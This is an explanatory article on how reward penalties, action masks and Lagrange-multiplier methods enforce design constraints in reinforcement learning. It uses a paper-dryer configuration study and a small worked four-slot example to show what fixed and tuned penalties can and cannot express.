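# What reward penalties and action masks can and cannot enforce in reinforcement learning

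## What are reward penalties and action masks, and what is said to be wrong with them?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a series of decisions that maximizes a numerical reward. Engineers use it for design, where the agent picks the parts of a machine one after another or places blocks on a chip. Designs usually have requirements that the reward does not capture. For example, a part may be scarce, too expensive to use everywhere, or unable to sit next to some other part. Engineers mostly enforce such requirements in one of two ways. A reward penalty lowers the reward during training when the agent breaks a requirement, and an action mask removes the forbidden choices before the agent chooses.

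Both methods are in current use. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) describes masking as standard in robotic assembly, combinatorial optimization and strategy games. *RulePlanner* (2026), on arranging blocks in three-dimensional chips, combines the two. A mask filters out invalid positions, and the reward includes measures of how well the layout follows the design rules.

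### The paper dryer

In *Reinforcement Learning Constrained Beam Search for Parameter Optimization of Paper Drying*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) configure an experimental dryer, about nine metres long, to dry paper with as little energy as possible. A conveyor belt carries the wet paper past a row of up to 12 positions, each holding one of four types of module. Slot-jet reattachment (SJR) and perforated-plate (PP) modules blow hot air at the sheet. Dielectrophoresis (DEP) modules speed up drying with an electric field, and solid plates (SP) close the position off; neither of these gets a supply of hot air. Each choice of module comes with one of 11 air temperatures between 80 and 190 °C, so there are 44 options per position and $44^{12}$, or about $5 \times 10^{19}$, possible configurations for a full row of 12.

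The agent works in a simulation of the dryer and builds the row from the entrance onwards, one module at a time. Before each choice it receives the state, a set of numbers giving the belt speed, the temperature and moisture of the paper, and the position reached. The state does not include which modules the agent has already placed. An action is one of the 44 combinations of module and temperature. The simulator calculates what that module does to the paper, which gives the next state, and the agent chooses again. One complete run, called an episode, ends when the moisture (the weight of the water divided by the weight of the dry fibre) has fallen from 1.5 to 0.2 or when the paper leaves the twelfth module. Such a set-up of states, actions and rewards is usually called a Markov decision process (MDP).

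The reward is the energy saved. To have something to compare against, Chen and colleagues took a fixed row of six SJR modules followed by six PP modules, and used a conventional optimiser to find the best single air temperature for it at each belt speed. The energy this row needs, $q_{\text{base}}$, lies between about 826 and 879 kilojoules per square metre of paper. At every step but the last, the agent's reward is zero. At the end of an episode in which its own row used energy $q$, it receives

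$$R = \begin{cases} q_{\text{base}} - q & \text{if the paper is dry} \\ q_{\text{base}} - q - 1000 & \text{if the paper is still wet after module 12.} \end{cases}$$

The agent learns a policy, in this case a small neural network, that gives each possible action a probability in each state. The probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is usually written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training consists of running episodes and adjusting $\theta$ to increase the expected reward. For the dryer, this took ten million steps, or about 20 days on a PC. Inference time is the period after training, when the weights no longer change and engineers use the policy to produce designs. The simplest way to use it is to take the most probable action at each position.

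Chen and colleagues trained their policy without restricting which modules it could combine, then imposed three design constraints. A design constraint is a requirement that the finished design, or the steps that build it, must meet regardless of the reward.

- The row may contain at most six SJR modules. These have the highest drying capacity, and the trained policy favours them, but they cost more to make, and too many of them may leave the other modules with too little air.
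- The row must contain at least three DEP modules. They dry slowly but draw less than 100 watts each. Chen and colleagues wanted them in the design even where the policy would not choose them.
- A DEP or SP module must keep the air temperature of the module before it, because the dryer does not actively supply hot air at those positions. The rule does not apply to the first module in the row, which has nothing before it.

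### The two mechanisms

A reward penalty is an amount subtracted from the reward during training when the agent violates a constraint. If $r$ is the ordinary reward and $\lambda$ the size of the penalty, the agent trains on $r - \lambda$ when there is a violation and on $r$ when there is none. Huang and Ontañón (2020), in *A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms*, describe the simplest version, a fixed deduction for every invalid action. In their experiments with a strategy game, they tried deductions of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, as well as no deduction. The dryer's reward already contains a penalty of 1000 for wet paper. This is larger than the whole baseline energy bill, so even a row that used no energy would score below zero if the paper came out wet. But the agent can still build such a row, because the penalty only trains it to make that row less probable.

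An action mask is a rule that sets the probability of forbidden actions to zero before the agent chooses. It acts on the last stage of the network. For each action $a$ the network first produces a raw score, the logit $l(a)$, and a function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{l(a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{l(a')}}$$

The mask replaces the logit of each forbidden action with $-\infty$, or in practice with a very large negative number (Huang and Ontañón give $-10^8$ as an example). Since $e^{-\infty} = 0$, the forbidden action's probability becomes zero, and the probabilities of the allowed actions are scaled up in proportion so that they sum to one. Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*, give an example with three actions whose logits all equal 1, so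 each has a probability of one third. Masking the third action changes the probabilities to one half, one half and zero.

The rule is outside the network. It is an ordinary function, written by a programmer, that takes a state and an action and returns 1 if the action is allowed or 0 if it is forbidden. Engineers can apply it when they use the policy and also during training, where it affects what the policy learns.

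An engineer's choice between a mask and a penalty depends partly on how much work it takes to check the constraint. Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026), in *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, describe the current practice as masking where a program can work out the valid actions in advance, and penalties where it cannot. Their example of the second case is civil engineering, where each action refines the design of a building and it may take an extensive simulation to check that the design is still acceptable. The dryer fits this division quite well. A mask can enforce the limit of six SJR modules in a row simply by counting them. Chen and colleagues used a penalty for the requirement that a row dry the paper, which can only be checked by running the simulator.

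### Kinds of constraint

A negative constraint forbids something, such as a seventh SJR module, and a positive constraint requires something, such as at least three DEP modules. "Exactly three DEP modules" combines a positive constraint (the minimum) with a negative one (the maximum), and Chen and colleagues enforce the two separately.

Constraints also differ in how much of the design one has to examine to check them. The literature on safe reinforcement learning makes a similar distinction, though not always in the same place. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) separates instantaneous constraints, which must hold at every time step, from cumulative ones, which limit the expected total of some cost over an episode. *Constraints as Rewards* (2025), on training robots, instead separates constraints on a specific time step, such as the robot's final pose,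 from constraints on an episode. Avoiding collisions is an instantaneous constraint in the survey but an episode constraint in the robotics paper. For designs, the simplest distinction is between per-step constraints, which can be checked from a single step and the one just before it, and whole-design constraints, which depend on the whole sequence.

The temperature rule for DEP and SP modules is negative and per-step. The SJR limit and the DEP minimum are both whole-design constraints, because both depend on a count over the row, but they behave differently as the row is built. The agent breaks the SJR limit when it places the seventh SJR module, and nothing it does later can repair that. It misses the DEP minimum by leaving modules out, and that becomes final only when too few positions remain. In a full row of 12, the agent can still reach the minimum of three if the first nine positions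 hold no DEP module, but not if the tenth also goes to another type. For per-step constraints, the difference between negative and positive more or less disappears, because "position 1 must hold a solid plate" means the same as "position 1 may not hold any of the other three types". So only the positive constraints on the whole design need separate attention.

### The complaint

In the abstract of their working paper, Chen and colleagues object that existing methods "either cannot be modified after training" or let engineers impose only some kinds of constraint. In the introduction, they are more careful and attribute a separate fault to each method.

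On their account, penalties are flexible about the type of constraint, because a reward function can both punish behavior the designer does not want and promote behavior the designer does want. But every constraint has to be in the reward before training begins. Suppose an agent has trained with a penalty for using more than six SJR modules. If the limit later rises to eight, the policy may go on stopping at six and miss the better designs that are now allowed. If it falls to four, the policy may go on placing six. Correcting this means fine-tuning or retraining the network with a new reward, and 20 days of training per change is not practical in a plant where the number of available modules changes often. Chen and colleagues, citing Huang and Ontañón, also object that penalties work badly when most of the available actions are invalid, because the agent then hardly ever gets a positive reward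 to learn from. This training problem would exist even if the constraints never changed.

Unlike penalties, masks can be changed at inference time. Stable-Baselines3's *Maskable PPO*, the documentation of a widely used implementation, shows that the user's program passes a list of allowed actions with each request for a decision, and that the list is optional outside training. To impose a new limit on SJR modules, engineers add a line to the function that produces the list and leave the weights unchanged, though the policy may not choose as well among the remaining actions. Chen and colleagues object that masks can impose only a limited range of constraints. For example, they write that it may be difficult to guarantee that a sequence includes a given number of desired actions, especially when the trained policy does not prefer those actions.

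According to the introduction, neither tool has both faults, although the abstract's "either … or" could lead readers to think that both tools are fixed after training and limited in what they can impose. The distinction matters in practice because someone whose only problem is a changing SJR limit can edit a mask and needs no new algorithm. Chen and colleagues impose the SJR limit and the temperature rule with masks at inference time. They need the new part of their method, a search that tracks many candidate rows at once, for the DEP minimum.

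Chen and colleagues also argue that a mask has difficulty guaranteeing that the desired actions appear at all, and that it cannot guarantee that they appear in the most sensible places, meaning those that reduce the reward least. They acknowledge that one could mask out all the other actions, and a DEP module is certain to follow at any position where one does that. So a mask can apparently reach the required count, at least if it starts early enough. The objection about placement is stronger, because a simple mask has no way to identify the best three positions. Chen and colleagues did not train an agent with penalties for the three constraints or try to force the DEP modules in with a mask, so their experiments do not show how badly either approach would have done.

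### A four-slot example

The dryer is too large to work through by hand, and each module's effect depends on how wet the paper is when it reaches that module. A much smaller, invented problem lets the reader check every claim by adding a few numbers. The agent fills a design's four slots from left to right, placing a module of type S, P or D in each. The table gives the units of energy that each type saves in each slot, and the reward for a design is the total saved across its four slots.

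| Module | Slot 1 | Slot 2 | Slot 3 | Slot 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| P | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

There are $3^4 = 81$ possible designs. Without constraints, the best is SSSS, worth 12 units, and a policy that has learned these savings perfectly will choose S in every slot. S stands for the SJR module, which the policy favours and the designer may want to limit. D stands for the DEP module, which the policy never picks on its own. Replacing one S with a D lowers the total to 10 in slot 1 or 2, and to 9 in slot 3 or 4.

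## How does a penalty in the reward enforce a constraint?

A fixed deduction treats every violation alike. More generally, the deduction can depend on the size of the violation, and at each step the agent trains on the penalized reward

$$\hat r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, c(s,a).$$

The cost $c(s,a)$ measures how badly action $a$ in state $s$ violates the constraint, and the penalty weight $\lambda$ sets how much reward the agent loses per unit of violation. The penalty changes only the reward, so an engineer can add one to almost any reinforcement learning method. Whether the agent learns to obey the constraint depends on how much reward it could gain by violating it.

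### Constraints on each step and on the final result

Bloor, Del Rio Chanona and Tsay (2025), in *Hierarchical RL-MPC for Demand Response Scheduling*, use the two usual forms of penalty. Their agent runs a simulated air separation unit, which extracts nitrogen from air and uses a lot of electricity. The plant can store nitrogen as a liquid, so the agent can cut the electricity bill by producing more while power is cheap. An episode is one day, divided into 96 steps. Some constraints apply throughout the day, such as the limit of 1,500 parts per million of impurities in the product. Another applies only at the end of the day, when the storage tank must hold 1,728,000 moles of nitrogen, half its permitted maximum, so that there is enough for the following days.

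Bloor and colleagues write a constraint on each step as $g(x) \le 0$, where $x$ is the state of the plant. For the impurity limit, $g$ is the impurity minus 1,500. The agent loses $\lambda g(x)$ at every step where $g$ is positive, so larger violations lead to larger deductions. They write the constraint on the final result as $h(x) \le 0$ and use two such conditions for the tank, one for too much nitrogen and one for too little. They deduct $\lambda h(x)^2$ at every step after a chosen activation time, rather than only at the last step, which gives the agent feedback throughout the last part of the day. This changes the constraint a little, because the agent now also loses reward if the tank is too empty some hours before the deadline, even if it would have refilled the tank in time.

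Squaring the shortfall also affects whether the penalty can eliminate it. Suppose that ending the day $h$ units short of the target saves $gh$ in electricity, for some constant $g$. With a penalty of $\lambda h$, the agent has no reason to fall short once $\lambda$ exceeds $g$. With a penalty of $\lambda h^2$, its best choice is to fall short by $h = g/(2\lambda)$, which shrinks as $\lambda$ grows but never reaches zero.

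### Obeying has to pay

A penalty weight can capture a limit on the number of modules, although no weight can capture certain other constraints. Suppose the four-slot design may contain at most two S modules, and the reward falls by $\lambda$ for each S beyond the second. The amount that an S or a P saves does not depend on its slot, so only the number of each matters.

| Design | Units saved | S modules over the limit | Score at λ = 0.5 | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 1.5 |
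|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSSS | 12 | 2 | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| SSSP | 11 | 1 | 10.5 | 10 | 9.5 |
| SSPP | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

SSSS scores $12 - 2\lambda$, which is more than SSPP's 10 when $\lambda$ is below 1. At $\lambda = 0.5$, a perfectly trained agent therefore chooses SSSS, which exceeds the limit by two S's but scores 11, because it is the best design under the reward the agent received. The constraint holds only if $\lambda$ is greater than 1, the amount the agent gains from each extra S. In general, the penalty per unit of violation must exceed the reward gained per unit of violation.

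An engineer who does not know that number can use an upper bound instead. No design in the example saves more than 12 units, so any $\lambda$ above 12 makes the score negative for every violation. The dryer's penalty of 1000 for wet paper works the same way.

Positive constraints work the same way. Suppose the design needs at least two D modules and the agent loses $\lambda$ for each one missing. SSSS then scores $12 - 2\lambda$, the best design with one D scores $10 - \lambda$, and the best design with two, DDSS, scores 8. Once $\lambda$ is greater than 2, the agent does best with DDSS. It also learns where the D modules belong, because SSDD meets the requirement equally well but saves only 6 units. Chen and colleagues doubt that a mask can place the required modules sensibly, but a penalty can if the requirement is known before training.

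The thresholds depend on everything else in the reward. If the engineer doubles all the savings, both thresholds double. They also depend on each other. When the limit of two S modules is already in force, a D replaces a P rather than an S, so the agent loses 1 unit instead of 2 and the threshold for the D penalty falls from 2 to 1. The engineer can work this out on paper for a four-slot problem, but has to guess and retrain for a real one. *A Dual Perspective of Reinforcement Learning for Imposing Policy Constraints* (De Cooman and Suykens, 2024) describes such manual tuning as slow and error-prone, since a change that corrects the agent's behavior in one situation can spoil it in another.

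### Late violations and large penalties

Most agents maximize a discounted total, in which a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for only $\gamma^t$ of its value. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number slightly below 1. Discounting makes learning more stable, but it also weakens any penalty that arrives late. Suppose $\gamma = 0.9$, and an action gains 1 unit now but causes a violation 50 steps later. From the agent's point of view the penalty is worth $0.9^{50}\lambda$, or about $0.0052\lambda$, so it deters the agent only if

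$$\lambda > \frac{1}{0.9^{50}} \approx 194.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a penalty of about 1.7 is enough. Even in the four-slot example, the threshold rises from 2 to about 2.7 if $\gamma = 0.9$ and the penalty for missing D modules comes after the last slot.

The dryer avoids this problem because its agent receives the energy saving and the wet-paper penalty together at the end of the episode, so discounting shrinks both equally. The air separation unit is more vulnerable to it because the agent pays for electricity at every step, while the tank level matters only at the last step. Starting the tank penalty earlier, as Bloor and colleagues do, reduces the gap between the two.

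Even if every $\lambda$ above some threshold gives the right design the highest reward, a very large $\lambda$ can keep the agent from finding that design by trial and error. Suppose again that the limit is two S modules, and that an untrained agent picks S, P and D with equal probability in every slot. An S in slot 1 saves one unit more than a P, but it also makes the design more likely to end up with too many S modules. The expected excess is 8/27 of a module after an S and 1/27 after a P, so choosing S raises the expected penalty by $7\lambda/27$. At $\lambda = 1.5$ this is about 0.4, less than the extra unit saved, and training makes S more probable. At $\lambda = 100$ it is about 26, and training makes S less probable. The switch happens at a $\lambda$ of roughly 3.9. The same calculation applies to the other slots, so a heavily penalized agent drifts towards PPPP, which saves 8 units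 instead of 10. Once it has almost stopped trying S, it has little chance of discovering that two S modules incur no penalty.

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) suggests that something similar happens in larger problems. An agent earns little reward early in training, so a large fixed penalty outweighs that reward, and the agent may learn to meet the constraint and nothing else. The difficulty grows with the share of invalid actions, and Huang and Ontañón compared penalties with masks in that situation.

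Bloor and colleagues trained one agent to control the plant directly and another to set only a production target, which a conventional controller carried out while handling the constraints explicitly. The second agent needed less exploration, learning a good policy in about 4,000 steps compared with nearly 7,000 for the first, and it met the constraints better. It also chose only one quantity instead of four, so the controller's handling of constraints may not explain the whole difference.

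### Lagrange multipliers

The direct way to find a good weight is to train with many different weights and compare the results. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025) did this in *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, testing 25 weights between 0.1 and 10 on each of eight simulated control tasks. Each training run for the dryer takes 20 days, so the same search would take 500 days on one PC. The usual alternative is to adjust the weight during training until the agent meets the constraint. A weight adjusted this way is called a Lagrange multiplier.

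The theory behind the method keeps the constraint separate from the reward. A constrained Markov decision process is a decision problem with a reward to maximize and a cost whose expected total must stay under a limit $d$. If $J_R(\pi)$ and $J_C(\pi)$ are the expected totals of reward and cost under policy $\pi$, the problem is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d.$$

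Lagrangian methods replace this with

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\ \max_\pi\ \big[\,J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,(J_C(\pi) - d)\,\big].$$

For a fixed $\lambda$, the inner maximization is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty. The outer minimization searches for the right penalty weight $\lambda$. It raises $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the limit, because a larger $\lambda$ then makes the bracket smaller, and lowers $\lambda$ when the policy is under the limit.

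Tessler and colleagues turned this into an algorithm for neural networks, Reward Constrained Policy Optimization (RCPO), which repeats four steps:

1. The agent acts with its current policy, and the program records the reward and cost of each step.
2. A second network, the critic, learns to predict the discounted total of $r - \lambda c$ from each state.
3. The program adjusts the policy's weights $\theta$ to increase that total, treating $\lambda$ as a constant.
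4. At the end of an episode with total cost $C$, the program sets $\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d))$, where $\eta$ is a small step size.

The critic learns fastest and $\lambda$ changes slowest, which gives the policy time to respond to one price before the next.

In the four-slot example, let the cost be the number of S modules beyond the second, with $d = 0$ and $\eta = 0.15$, and suppose the agent learns the best design for each $\lambda$ before the next update. It starts with $\lambda = 0$ and builds SSSS, which has a cost of 2, so each update raises $\lambda$ by 0.3 until the design changes. The updates don't require knowing in advance that the threshold is 1. After four updates, $\lambda$ is 1.2 and the agent switches to SSPP. The cost is now zero, so $\lambda$ stays at 1.2.

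Step 4 also corrects for discounting, because it uses the original, undiscounted constraint. If discounting makes a late penalty too weak, the violations continue and $\lambda$ keeps rising, in principle to 194 or higher.

Tessler and colleagues prove that RCPO converges to a policy within the limit. The proof assumes that whenever a policy exceeds the limit, some small change to the policy would reduce the excess. They tested RCPO on six simulated robots, which had to move while using at most 25% torque on average, a limit meant to make the motors last longer. The table gives the torque, with the reward in brackets.

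| Robot | No penalty | Fixed λ = 0.1 | Fixed λ = 100 | RCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% (94) | 32.8% (17) | 2.4% (12) | 24.0% (73) |
| Walker2d | 24.6% (3,364) | 13.6% (824) | 17.8% (266) | 25.2% (592) |
| Hopper | 31.5% (2,611) | 15.7% (866) | 14.3% (329) | 26.0% (1,139) |
| Humanoid | 28.6% (617) | 28.5% (1,152) | 30.5% (119) | 24.3% (606) |
| HalfCheetah | 37.8% (2,990) | 13.9% (−0.4) | 13.9% (−2.4) | 26.7% (1,547) |
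| Ant | 36.7% (1,313) | 16.6% (1,012) | 16.7% (957) | 15.2% (1,032) |

No fixed weight suits all six robots. A weight of 0.1 was too small for Swimmer, but with the same weight the HalfCheetah agent stayed well within the limit and earned no reward. RCPO came much closer to the limit on most of the robots, but it stayed within the limit on only three and went slightly over on the other three. On Walker2d, RCPO did worse than the agent without a penalty, which already met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward.

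De Cooman and Suykens have since extended the approach to other kinds of constraint, including limits on costs that depend on two consecutive actions. The dryer's temperature rule for DEP and SP modules is one such limit.

### How reliably do tuned penalties meet their limits?

Adjusting $\lambda$ can go wrong even in the four-slot example. Suppose the engineer writes the same limit differently, with the total number of S modules as the cost and $d = 2$. At $\lambda = 0.9$, an S is worth $3 - 0.9 = 2.1$ to the agent, slightly more than a P, so it builds SSSS. That is two over the limit, so $\lambda$ rises to 1.2. An S is then worth 1.8, so the agent builds PPPP. That is two under the limit, so $\lambda$ falls back to 0.9, and the agent alternates between the two designs forever. The designs contain two S modules on average, which is all that a constrained Markov decision process requires,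 but half of them break the limit and the rest contain no S modules at all.

A neural network changes more gradually than this but shows the same tendency. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) traces it to the update rule, which makes $\lambda$ a running sum of past violations. The sum keeps growing while the cost is above the limit, so $\lambda$ is too high by the time the cost has come down. The paper adds one term that responds to the current violation and another that responds to how fast the cost is changing, a scheme known as PID control. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses a controller that estimates disturbances and gradually tightens the limit, starting from the agent's initial cost. On CarPush, a simulated driving task, the ordinary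 multiplier combined with PPO (the training algorithm that Chen and colleagues also used) led to violations 68% of the time during training. PID control reduced this to 62% and the new controller to 42%.

Violations during training can be dangerous for a robot that learns in the real world, but they are harmless for an agent that designs dryers in a simulator, where only the finished policy matters. Automatic tuning is better at keeping the finished policy within its limit than at preventing violations during training, but it still fails in some cases. Spoor and colleagues trained agents on their eight tasks with two cost limits each and measured the average cost over the last 5% of training. By their figures, the ordinary multiplier stayed within the limit in 12 of the 16 cases and PID control in 9. The best fixed weight from their search also stayed within it in 9, so automatic tuning did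 at least as well in one training run as a search over 25 weights. The ordinary multiplier's misses were small, at worst an average cost of 27.75 against a limit of 25. PID control's worst miss was 27.47 against a limit of 10, although Spoor and colleagues tried only one setting of its parameters.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) report similar near misses in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. On HASARD, a set of tasks that the agent sees through first-person images, the ordinary multiplier with PPO exceeded the limit in 15 of 18 settings, nearly always by less than 15%. Their own method met the limit in all 18. It solves a small optimization problem for $\lambda$ after each batch of episodes, whereas the ordinary method adjusts $\lambda$ in small steps. It also begins to penalize before the average cost reaches the limit, starting at half the limit if every episode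 has the same cost. This early start explains part of the improvement, but probably not all of it. When Yu and colleagues gave a simpler method the same early start on a task with a walking robot, the cost was above the limit in 25% of training updates, compared with 7% for their own method.

All these figures are averages, but an engineer who builds one dryer needs that design to be valid. Spoor and colleagues note that a method with an acceptable average can still produce individual training runs that break the limit, and they call Lagrangian methods "not strict constraint enforcers by design". Single episodes vary even more. For a driving task, *Saute RL* (2022) reports an average cost of about 17 for an agent with a Lagrange multiplier, but a tenth of the agent's training episodes had a cost of 51 or more. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) notes that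 Lagrangian methods dominate model-free safe reinforcement learning, and that formal guarantees for them remain hard to obtain.

A partial remedy for a design constraint, used in the first version of the four-slot example, is to count only the excess over the limit as cost and set $d$ to zero. Designs within the limit then can't offset designs over it in the average. But $C - d$ is then never negative, so $\lambda$ can rise but not fall. A policy that gives every action some probability will occasionally exceed the limit, and each time it does, $\lambda$ rises further towards the large values that discourage exploration.

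Automatic tuning therefore removes most, but not all, of the guesswork about $\lambda$. According to OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, results are still sensitive to the starting value of $\lambda$ and its step size. If these are too large, the agent may earn little reward, and if they are too small, it may violate the constraint.

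Tuning the multiplier still produces a network with fixed weights. RCPO returns only those weights, $\theta$. The multiplier is not used when the policy runs, so it cannot adjust the policy if the limit later changes.

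## Which constraints can a reward function not express?

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between two actions. Action $a$ earns a reward of 1 and has a cost of 1, while action $b$ earns nothing and costs nothing. The expected cost may not exceed 0.3. For example, a factory might have enough of a scarce part for at most 30% of its machines, with $a$ building a machine with the part and $b$ building one without it. If the agent chooses $a$ with probability $p$, its expected reward and expected cost both equal $p$, so the best policy within the limit chooses $a$ 30% of the time.

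With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the agent's expected score is

$$p - \lambda p = (1-\lambda)\,p.$$

If $\lambda$ is below 1, the score rises with $p$ and the agent always chooses $a$. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the score falls with $p$ and the agent always chooses $b$. If $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every $p$ scores zero, so 30% is no better than any other share. So neither an engineer nor an algorithm can find a fixed weight that makes 30% the only optimal share.

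*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, gives the general reason. For any fixed penalty weight, the penalized problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, which always has a best policy that makes no random choices, but a constrained problem may need random choices. At the right weight, the correct policy is one of the best, but it ties with others that break the limit or leave part of the allowance unused. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy et al., 2021) extends the negative result to the wider class of goals that are convex functions of how often the agent visits each state and takes each action.

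Many training algorithms also give the agent a small bonus for acting randomly, and this changes the result. De Cooman and Suykens show that the best policy is then a Boltzmann policy, which gives better actions a higher probability without ruling out the rest. In the example, with a bonus of 0.1 times the entropy (a measure of randomness), a weight of about 1.085 makes 30% the single best choice. But the bonus encourages randomness in every state, including those where the engineer wants none.

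### Changing the multiplier while the agent acts

*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes the same failure in an agent that monitors three regions. From region 0 the agent must move to region 1 or 2, and from either of those it can stay or go back. It must spend at least a third of its time in region 1 and at least a third in region 2, while maximizing its time in region 0. Tossing a coin between the two available moves achieves this. Rewarding time in regions 1 and 2 with fixed weights does not. If both weights are below 1, the agent returns to region 0 at every opportunity. If the larger weight exceeds 1, the agent stays in that weight's region forever. If both weights equal 1, all policies score the same.

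Their remedy makes the Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ part of the state. During training, the program samples many values of $\lambda$, and the agent learns a single network that acts well for each of them. After training, $\lambda$ starts at zero, and the program keeps updating it while the agent runs, with the rule that RCPO uses during training.

In the 30% example with a step size of 0.1, each $a$ raises $\lambda$ by $0.1 \times (1 - 0.3) = 0.07$ and each $b$ lowers it by 0.03. The agent chooses $a$ until $\lambda$ passes 1, then switches between the two. Keeping $\lambda$ close to 1 takes three $a$'s for every seven $b$'s, which is the required 30%. The multiplier serves as a memory because dividing it by the step size gives the number of $a$'s so far in excess of 30%. Since $\lambda$ settles near 1, the excess settles near ten, so the agent chooses $a$ about 40 times in the first 100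 choices and about 310 times in the first 1,000.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that the long-run average meets every constraint with probability one, provided that some policy can meet them all with room to spare. The average reward falls short of the best possible by at most $\eta B^2/2$ (about 0.025 in the example), where $\eta$ is the step size and $B$ is the largest gap between a single step's cost and the limit. They also tested the method on a larger monitoring task in which four regions needed at least 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time. All 100 runs of 200,000 steps met all four requirements.

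At any moment, though, the agent in the 30% example follows a policy that always chooses $a$ or always chooses $b$, and neither is correct. Engineers therefore can't freeze $\lambda$ and keep the resulting policy, as they do with RCPO. However, they can change the limit without retraining, because it affects only the updates made while the agent is in use. A long-run average doesn't help with constraints on a single design, which a reward may fail to express because the reward depends on too little information.

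### Rules that link two choices

Reinforcement learning researchers often assume that any goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of some reward, a claim called the reward hypothesis. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) examines this claim for Markov rewards, which depend only on the current state and action, not on the history. In the paper's setup, a designer, Alice, must convey a task to an agent, Bob, through such a reward. The task can take three forms.

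- A set of acceptable policies. All of them must score equally well, and better than every other policy. In a looser version, their scores may differ as long as each beats every unacceptable policy.
- A partial ordering of policies. Alice may call some policies great, some good and some bad, and leave the rest unranked.
- A partial ordering of trajectories, the sequences of states and actions that the agent passes through. This allows tasks such as reaching a goal within 30 steps or, failing that, a nearer goal within 20.

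For each form, Abel and colleagues find tasks that no Markov reward can express. Their main counterexample has two states and two actions, and the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state. The same argument works for a rule that two choices must match. Suppose a design has two slots, both slots must hold the same type of module, S or P, and the state contains only the slot number. The reward then consists of four numbers, such as $r_1(S)$ for an S in slot 1. Both acceptable designs, SS and PP, must beat both unacceptable ones, SP and PS. Adding the scores of each pair gives

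$$\underbrace{r_1(S)+r_2(S)}_{SS} + \underbrace{r_1(P)+r_2(P)}_{PP} \;>\; \underbrace{r_1(S)+r_2(P)}_{SP} + \underbrace{r_1(P)+r_2(S)}_{PS}.$$

But the two sides contain the same four numbers, so they are equal and no such reward exists. Discounting doesn't change this, because it multiplies the slot 2 rewards on both sides by the same factor.

The dryer's temperature rule for DEP and SP modules has this form, because it links two consecutive choices and the agent's state doesn't include the previous module's temperature.

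Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. For a set of acceptable policies, it works as follows.

1. The program lists the acceptable policies and their "fringe", meaning every policy that differs from an acceptable one in exactly one state.
2. For each policy on either list, it calculates how often the policy visits each state, with later visits discounted. The policy's score is then a weighted sum of the unknown rewards.
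3. It requires all acceptable policies to have the same score, and every fringe policy to score at least $\epsilon$ less.
4. It uses linear programming, a standard method for optimizing under linear conditions, to find the rewards that make $\epsilon$ as large as possible. If $\epsilon$ is above zero, it returns those rewards. Otherwise it reports that none exist.

In the two-slot example, the acceptable policies are SS and PP, and the fringe is SP and PS. The largest possible $\epsilon$ is zero, so the program reports that no suitable reward exists.

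The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs a complete model of a finite environment and an explicit list of acceptable policies, which nobody could write for the dryer. Abel and colleagues ran it on random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting some tasks were inexpressible, and the share of inexpressible tasks grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task may be expressible in each of two environments even though no single reward function works in both.

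### Ranking every policy

A reward function can express a single target policy much more easily than a set of policies. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) points out that any policy that makes no random choices and depends only on the current state is optimal under some Markov reward. In the four-slot example, rewarding the agent for an S in each of the first two slots and a P in each of the last two produces SSPP, the best design with at most two S modules. But to write this reward, the engineer must already know the best design, which is what the agent was being trained to find.

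Skalse and Abate therefore set a stricter standard, under which the reward must rank all policies correctly. They reason that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex problem, so the reward must also distinguish better from worse among imperfect policies. Markov rewards cannot meet this standard for most tasks of three types.

Multi-objective tasks combine several rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking of policies in such a task only if the ranking follows a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Suppose a factory wants to fit a scarce part to as many machines as possible, but to no more than 30% of them. If a policy fits the part with probability $p$, it should rank higher as $p$ rises from 0 to 0.3, then drop below the policy that never uses the part. The score under any single reward for fitting or leaving out the part is a straight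 line in $p$, so it cannot rise and then drop. Except in degenerate cases, the theorem also excludes strict priorities, where a second reward only breaks ties in the first, and rankings by the worst of several rewards.

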